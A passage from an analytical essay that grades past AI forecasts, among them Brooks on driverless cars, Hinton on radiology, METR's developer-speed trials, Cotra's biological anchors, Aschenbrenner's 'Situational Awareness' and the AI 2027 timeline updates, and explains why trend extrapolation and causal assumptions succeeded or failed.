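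Brooks can still defend his forecast because he doesn't count a car as self-driving if people sometimes help it remotely. In calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader called this "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and noted that Waymo's test cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. A disengagement is when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. That figure doesn't quite address Brooks's objection, which concerns staff who advise a car remotely while it keeps driving, though a passenger alone in the back seat would probably agree with the reader.

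Extrapolating the trend in disengagements would also have misled forecasters. Waymo's test cars went about 1,200 miles between disengagements in 2015 and about 11,000 in 2018. Six more years of growth at that rate would have given roughly 900,000 miles in 2024, about 90 times the actual figure. But a forecaster who saw the flat trend after 2018 and predicted no further progress would have missed the launch of a working service. Miles between disengagements depend on which streets a company tests on and which takeovers it reports, so they were a poor measure of progress in both periods.

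"No earlier than" predictions also favor a pessimist, because they count as correct even if the thing is never built. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* counts several of Brooks's predictions about space tourism as accurate simply because the deadlines had passed. By January 2026 Brooks had graded every prediction dated before 2030, including some that were not yet due, and had 19 left. Five of those are only that something will not happen in his lifetime.

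A bet avoids the problem of grading one's own work, because two people with opposite interests have to agree on the result. In 2010, Lee bet a friend, Ryan Avent, about the future of autonomous vehicles. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won.

Brooks's revisions were less successful than his original list. In January 2023 he wrote that things would go "even slower than I thought five years ago", just before Waymo's rapid growth and the release of GPT-4. He also called driverless taxis "decades away from profitability", a forecast that is still unresolved. His newer forecast in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) is more useful because it names a key measure to watch, the rate of human intervention. He expects Waymo and Amazon's Zoox to decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States by 2036.

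How often the cars need human help largely determines labour costs. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and needs help every 10,000 miles makes 200 calls a week, which a few people can answer. If the cars need help every ten miles, they make 200,000 calls a week, which would take about 400 full-time staff to answer at five minutes per call.

Brooks's dates for household robots were later still. He expected a laboratory robot that could get around almost any US home, with its stairs and clutter, no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In a 2025 essay he gave two physical reasons for doubting the current human-shaped robots. The first is that developers train them largely on video, which doesn't record touch, although human hands rely on thousands of touch sensors. The second is that a robot twice as tall as another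 of the same shape weighs eight times as much, so a fall that is harmless in a small robot could badly hurt someone standing near a large one.

None of the product dates has arrived yet. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, which its staff planned to control remotely during chores it had not learned. If customers accept that arrangement, judging Brooks's forecast for 2030 may again depend on how much human help a robot is allowed. So far he has done better than the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who expected laundry-folding robots too early.

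### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. A US doctor trains for about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so the advice made sense if the forecast was right.

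A trend supported the forecast. The error rate of the best networks on ImageNet had fallen from about 15% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015, lower than the roughly 5% often estimated for people. A month after the talk, researchers at Google reported that a network could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as eye doctors.

The forecast of accuracy came partly true. By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, many of which do one narrow task well, such as flagging a possible stroke. But accuracy often fell when the images came from somewhere new. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia scored 0.93 on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.82 on those from another hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. General models were still weak on hard cases nine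 years after Hinton spoke. On a set of difficult scans in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Newer models have done better.

The forecast that accurate AI would replace radiologists was wrong. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology and struggled to fill vacancies. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that his 2016 remark had been too broad and that he had meant only the analysis of images.

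Reading images is a smaller part of a radiologist's job than outsiders tend to think. A study at three Canadian hospitals, published in 2013, three years before the forecast, found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on other work, such as advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. If software halved the time spent reading images, it would save 18% of a radiologist's day, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had risen by 22%. Extrapolating ImageNet scores, however accurately, would not have shown how radiologists divided their time.

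### Programmers who expected to work faster

Software development looked like an easier case for adoption, because AI was already good at it, nobody needed a licence and programmers could install the tools themselves. In 2025 METR tested whether the tools saved time. It recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects and had them list 246 tasks they needed to do. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

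The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Even after doing the tasks, the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The trial's details suggest why. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew things about them that weren't written down. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and lost time checking and repairing them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this gap more closely with 18 tasks from two of the same projects, which had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. None of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge, because it lacked things like documentation or adequate tests.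 A benchmark that ran only the projects' tests would have scored those attempts as successes.

Those obstacles shrank within a year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models do speed developers up. In the follow-up trial, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the true effect was larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. They did not want to risk working without it. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

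A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that unwritten knowledge would cancel out the benefit of AI would have been right about the first trial, when nearly everyone else was wrong, but mistaken to extend that prediction to 2026. The expert forecasts of a large speed-up may turn out to have been too early, though we can't tell from the later trials by how much.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

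Benchmark trends can now be checked against companies' records of their own work. Naam converts Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style time horizons and compares them with data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

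OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents completed delegated research tasks without help. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
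| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result for 80% success, 16 minutes, is close to Naam's 12 minutes and supports Naam's observation that this horizon has grown slowly. But two groups of tasks barely test the curve, and 16 minutes lies far outside both. The 50% horizon grew faster, by 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. So the trend does appear in real work, starting from a much lower level, although some of the growth may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

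The gap is also smaller at 50% success. METR's best figure for public models, 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Naam's ratio of 133 depends on an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, whereas METR's results suggest about 4.5 to 7 hours for the best public models. Much of the largest gap therefore reflects the difference between an extrapolation and benchmark results, rather than between benchmark results and real work.

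Different definitions of a task's length could explain much of the remaining gap. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. METR's comparison of contractors with its own staff suggests that a 27-hour task might take someone who knows the project 1.5 to 5.4 hours. OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours is within that range, but the two are comparable only if the company's time estimates refer to its own staff.

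One objection Naam lists is that researchers sometimes ask for the impossible. This affects an 80% success threshold far more than a 50% one. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% of them to reach 50%. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Nearly all of METR's tasks have a known solution. Still, employers also have to deal with ill-posed requests, and a person would often notice the problem and ask about it.

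The companies' own accounts support Naam's general point that AI still needs a lot of help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also said it had met its goal, set a year earlier, of building an automated "research intern" by that month. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a researcher a few days. If the definition didn't include human direction, the claim would be hard to reconcile with the company's own success rates.

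Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components. That finding concerns the pace of the whole process, so it doesn't confirm a nine-minute horizon. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

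### Revenue that outran the forecasts

Despite these obstacles, AI companies sold far more than forecasters predicted. At the end of 2025 the combined annualised revenue of three leading developers was $30.4 billion, almost twice what respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected. Epoch AI notes that these respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. It suspects that they did worse on such questions than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

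Revenue from AI tools doesn't measure how many workers they replace. A programmer will pay for a tool that fails half the time if checking its work is quicker than doing the job, but a taxi company can't remove the driver from a car that fails that often. The $30.4 billion was only about 0.2% of what US employers pay their workers in a year, so it could grow many times larger without AI taking over many whole jobs.

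AI use has spread quickly in software, where mistakes are usually easy to undo. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among active users of OpenAI's products at organisations other than OpenAI, the share using its coding agent, Codex, rose from almost nothing in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. In a sample of individual Codex users, about a quarter had delegated at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours, though Codex may not have completed all of these tasks.

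### Obstacles that were visible in advance

The unwritten parts of a job were the easiest obstacle to foresee, because forecasters could have asked the people who do the work. Radiologists could have described their working week to Hinton, and maintainers of a large software project know how much of its history is in their heads. But as METR's second trial showed, knowing that such an obstacle exists is little help in predicting how long it will last.

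Forecasters could also have taken liability into account, because the law on medical negligence and car accidents existed before the technology did. In 2018 US regulators authorised the first AI system to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Its maker accepted liability for the system's errors and carried malpractice insurance. It could afford to do so because the system made only one well-tested diagnosis. Few companies would accept liability for everything a radiologist might find on a scan. A forecaster in 2016 could therefore have predicted that narrow, repetitive diagnoses would be automated first.

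Cost was much harder to judge. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at customer prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. Axios describes the company's internal use as a picture of what happens when cost and access stop being obstacles, so it is a poor guide to when ordinary offices will work that way. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, but users keep moving to better models and running more of them, so a forecaster would have to predict both prices and usage.

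Outsiders could work out how reliable driverless cars would have to be, but not when they would get there. Statistics on human drivers had long shown the level of safety required, and RAND's calculation showed how much driving it would take to prove that a car had reached it. Neither showed how fast cars would learn to cope with mattresses and police officers, or that Waymo would put driverless taxis on the road with people on call to advise them.

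## Forecasts that join trends to causal assumptions

Several of the best-known AI forecasts combine trend extrapolation with mechanism-informed judgment. The forecaster extends the trend in a measured input, such as training compute, and adds a causal assumption about how much of that input an ability requires. The forecast date is when the input is projected to reach that amount.

If the input multiplies by g every year and must grow by a factor of R in total, the wait in years is

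log R / log g

The trend gives the growth in compute, g, and the causal rule gives the compute required, R. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times as much compute as today's largest training run. If compute multiplies by 3.6 a year, the wait is 21.6 years. If it multiplies by 10.7, the wait is 11.7 years. If 3.6 is right but the rule overstates the requirement a hundredfold, correcting the rule shortens the wait only from 21.6 years to 18. When the required increase is this large, a threefold error in yearly growth changes the forecast far more than a hundredfold error in the requirement.

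### Cotra's comparison with the brain

Both growth rates come from the debate over Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the leading forecast of its kind in the early 2020s. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra first projected how much compute developers could afford, based on growth in spending and falling chip prices. She then allowed for better algorithms, which let developers get the same result with less compute. Multiplying the amount of compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute".

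To estimate the computation required, Cotra averaged several estimates based on biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, treating the contribution of every animal except nematode worms as negligible. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s.

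Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, although she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which rose about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she expected, and this accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall.

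Cotra started from a study of image-recognition networks, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered this rate because researchers could tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark, but not to a general system that nobody had built, and because a general system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The measured trend was already too slow for the largest models, so her causal adjustment moved the estimate further from the truth. It caused about a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

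Better trend data later moved the forecast more than a new causal rule did. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a rule for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030, another 13 years earlier. Astral Codex Ten counts the 2030 date as a success because it matches current expectations. That is weak support, since no AI has reached the milestone and many people who hold those expectations use similar models.

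Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He did not trust the biological comparisons, because a machine that works differently from the brain might need far more or far less computation. He also expected a change of method too large to model as a steady gain in efficiency. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, and a chart of engine efficiency would not have explained why. He argued that if neural networks needed until the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find something better, so the forecast date should be earlier either way.

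Yudkowsky's conclusion that the 2050s were too late looks right, but so far that is because neural networks improved quickly, and no other approach has replaced them. Astral Codex Ten treats reasoning models as a bend in the trend rather than the kind of break he had in mind, though a stricter critic could count them as a partial success for him.

His doubts about the brain as a comparison remain untested. Using only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours or days hardly changes the model's dates, because the extreme estimates from the other anchors cancel out. This protects the forecast from a poor choice of anchor, but an accurate date would be little evidence that the brain was the right comparison.

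Two other critics raised more practical objections. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, really depended on one or two inputs, chiefly Moore's law, and noted in passing that its figure for algorithms came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities that were uncertain and could change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast.

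### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo used some of Cotra's trends in "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote it as a story, working out what seemed most likely in each year given what he had written for the year before.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained how he made his predictions in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He predicted the size and cost of models by extending curves, and their use by asking what developers would obviously try next. Once a model predicts text well, developers can train it to chat, then to write notes to itself before answering, and then to work in groups in which some copies check the work of others. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks.

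| Predicted for | Prediction | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training costs over $100 million, which revenue recoups in about a year | Trend | Correct |
| 2024 | Largest training run of about 580,000 petaflop/s-days | Trend | Close: Grok 2 used about 350,000 |
| 2024 | US restricts chip exports to China | Politics | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2024 | Chip shortage eases as new factories open | Industry | Wrong |
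| 2024 | AI propaganda spreads and starts to split the internet by ideology | Politics | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers care more about running models longer than making them bigger | How models would be used | Correct, and slightly late |
| 2025 | Training on games such as Diplomacy produces capable agents | How models would be used | Agents came from training on mathematics, code and web research |
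| 2026 | AI assistants come into wide use | How models would be used | Correct |

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share graded right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. Technical predictions did better than social ones. The totals are rough because the grader relied mostly on intuition and spent about an hour grading. For example, the grader was impressed by the prediction that 2024's models would not be much bigger than 2023's, but Collier counts it as a miss because developers did train some bigger ones.

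Kokotajlo got good figures for cost and compute from the curves, but no curve available in 2021 pointed to models that write notes to themselves. He predicted those by reasoning about how models would be used. That reasoning was much less reliable about details and dates. He wrote that in 2024 a model's stream of notes would still tend to drift into gibberish, but OpenAI's o1 made good use of one that September. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and now says he should have worked out the business case, since processing the images is expensive and would bring in little revenue. He attributes getting so many of the exact years right partly to luck.

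Kokotajlo's forecasts about propaganda were wrong for a different reason. In 2021 he saw technology companies taking political sides in their moderation decisions and assumed that AI would strengthen the trend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Kokotajlo suggests that the companies stopped taking sides so openly, although he thinks hidden influence may be larger than anyone can measure. Either way, being right about what language models could do was not enough to predict how political campaigns and companies would use them.

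### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI that spring, published "Situational Awareness", an essay that called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Its section *From GPT-4 to AGI* bases the forecast on adding up orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, and algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same rate, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by almost five orders of magnitude, or nearly 100,000-fold, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner gave a range of three to six orders of magnitude.

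Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" assumes that equal proportional increases in effective compute bring equal jumps in ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between them. He argued that another increase of that size would produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job.

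He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which meant giving models tools, longer memory and more time to work on a problem. He left it out of the sum because it can't be measured in the same unit as the other two, but he roughly sketched how large it could be. In the board game Hex, using 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could make up for one order of magnitude less in training. If the same held for language models, running them 10,000 times longer on a problem would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training compute.

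The two trends have held up well. Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner assumed. Like Cotra, he relied partly on evidence from image networks, but the study he used covered 2012 to 2021 and found gains nearly twice as fast as the study she used, which was on the same benchmark.

If training compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the largest run would have used about 15 times GPT-4's compute by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 25 times GPT-4's. By mid-2026 the projection had risen to 42 times, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run. The apparent slowdown may not be real, because developers disclose so little.

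Aschenbrenner's third source of progress led to his most impressive prediction. He wrote that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and think for much longer, and OpenAI released o1 three months later. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sees real foresight in this even after allowing for what he may have learned while working at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner also expected models to master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best model then scored about 60%, and by May 2026 one had scored 94%.

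In most published scorecards, Aschenbrenner's technical and infrastructure forecasts did well, but Dubach finds that his political ones did not. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading AI projects by 2027 or 2028. By May 2026 the laboratories were still separate companies, Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars he wanted, and the government had loosened chip export controls instead of tightening them. Some of his deadlines have not arrived yet.

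Graders disagree about which of his other forecasts missed most clearly. Some point to AI revenue, which he expected to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $60 billion that spring, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. Others consider an error of less than a factor of two minor, and point to his claim that openly available models would fall far behind. In mid-2026 the best open models were only about three to six months behind the leaders.

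None of these grades tests the rule that turns effective compute into ability. The deadline for AI to do the work of an AI researcher is the end of 2027, and the comparisons with school ages are too loose to check before then. For example, AI that settles Millennium Prize Problems but can't do many ordinary office jobs has no obvious school age.

### AI 2027 and the measurement of pace

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. By the end of 2026, the scenario's leading company makes progress on AI software 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. It has superhuman programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. These events come somewhat earlier than in the authors' median forecasts.

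AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events by estimating a "pace of progress", which is in effect the scenario's time to reach a given level divided by the actual time. If the scenario had revenue reaching a level after six months and it actually took ten, the pace is 60%.

By February 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the forecast pace, but individual results varied widely. The SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in the summer of 2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace predicted by the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

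The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the categories gives 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The median of those predictions is 84%. The team prefers the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.

The causal rule got the lowest grade, with AI's speed-up of research advancing at just 17% of the scenario's pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that they had set the starting level too high in April 2025, and that the rise since then was similar to what they had expected. For example, if the scenario has the speed-up rise from 1.2 to 1.4 over ten months, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25, the increase is the same. The scenario reached 1.25 after two and a half months, however, so the pace is 25%. The low grade therefore reflects a wrong starting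 point more than slow growth. The error still matters because it affects the scenario's most important assumption, and a smaller speed-up at the start delays everything that follows from it.

In the scenario, the final acceleration ran from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team put the period later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

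In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with a central figure of 75%. Some of the rise may come from a change in what they counted, because they dropped the older predictions, including the 2025 benchmark scores that were lower than predicted and the compute forecasts that had done well.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

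FutureSearch, a forecasting company that studied the AI 2027 models before publication, made its own version, with a median of 2032 for superhuman programmers. It attributed the later date to research bottlenecks, commercial pressures on the laboratories, and government intervention. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, moved towards that view during 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point.

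The table shows how the forecasts moved, though their milestones differ. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone comes when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
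| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2031 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

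In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed both the trend and the rule (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

The faster trend brings the forecast forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement by only six more. An 80% horizon of 1.5 hours must double 12 times to reach three working years, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. It must double 10.4 times to reach one working year, which takes about 42 months at the new rate. Counting from April 2026, that is the autumn of 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median. The rest of the difference comes from the assumption that growth will speed up.

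FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its date forward by just one year. Some of the friction FutureSearch had predicted did appear. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. But the update expresses doubt that such friction will slow development as much as FutureSearch had assumed.

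METR's November report on the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic then moved the AI 2027 team much further. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone has raised the pace 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's figure was 1.9, but that applied only to software, while the 1.7 covers all progress. If half of progress comes from software and half from compute, which AI doesn't yet speed up, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast to raise the total 1.7-fold.

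Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The team had lowered this causal assumption in 2025, and the METR report suggests that they lowered it too much. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, and the scenario would still be ahead of reality. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

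### What the feedback rule adds

The November update compares the causal model with several simple extrapolations of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. This is at least five months earlier than the extrapolations, mainly because the model starts from a higher level of research taste and includes the effect of automation on later progress.

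That adjusted result deserves caution. If fewer than 4% of simulations match what happened, the team keeps fewer than 400 out of 10,000, and those have unusual settings. Filtering helps if only the model's settings were wrong, but it can't fix a wrong rule in the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

The dispute about feedback depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each step of progress raises research effort by 50%. If each step is 40% harder than the last, it takes 7% less time, and after ten steps the time per step has halved. If each step is 60% harder, it takes 7% more time, and after ten steps the time per step has almost doubled. Whether progress explodes or slows down can therefore depend on a small difference in how quickly research gets harder, which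 nobody has measured well.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration in the first case leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence in the METR report that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

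One forecast from the feedback rule can almost be checked. On a central trajectory at AI 2027's speed, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November results suggest roughly 4.5 to 7 hours for public models, so the scenario's figure was about 20 times too high. Starting from METR's March 2025 results, a doubling every seven months would have given between one and two hours, too low by a factor of about four. A doubling every four months would have given 5 to 8 hours, very close to the estimate. In February the scenario's central curve had looked almost exactly right, because accelerating growth is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth until late.

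Unreleased models may do better, but hardly 20 times better. The feedback rule therefore predicted time horizons less well than either plain trend, even though its assumption about how much AI would speed up research now looks roughly right or even too cautious. Its weak part was the link it assumed between research speedup and time horizons. Lifland and colleagues had already begun to move away from that link in August, when they gave most weight to AI's measured effect on programmers' speed because nobody knew what time horizon would mean coding was fully automated.
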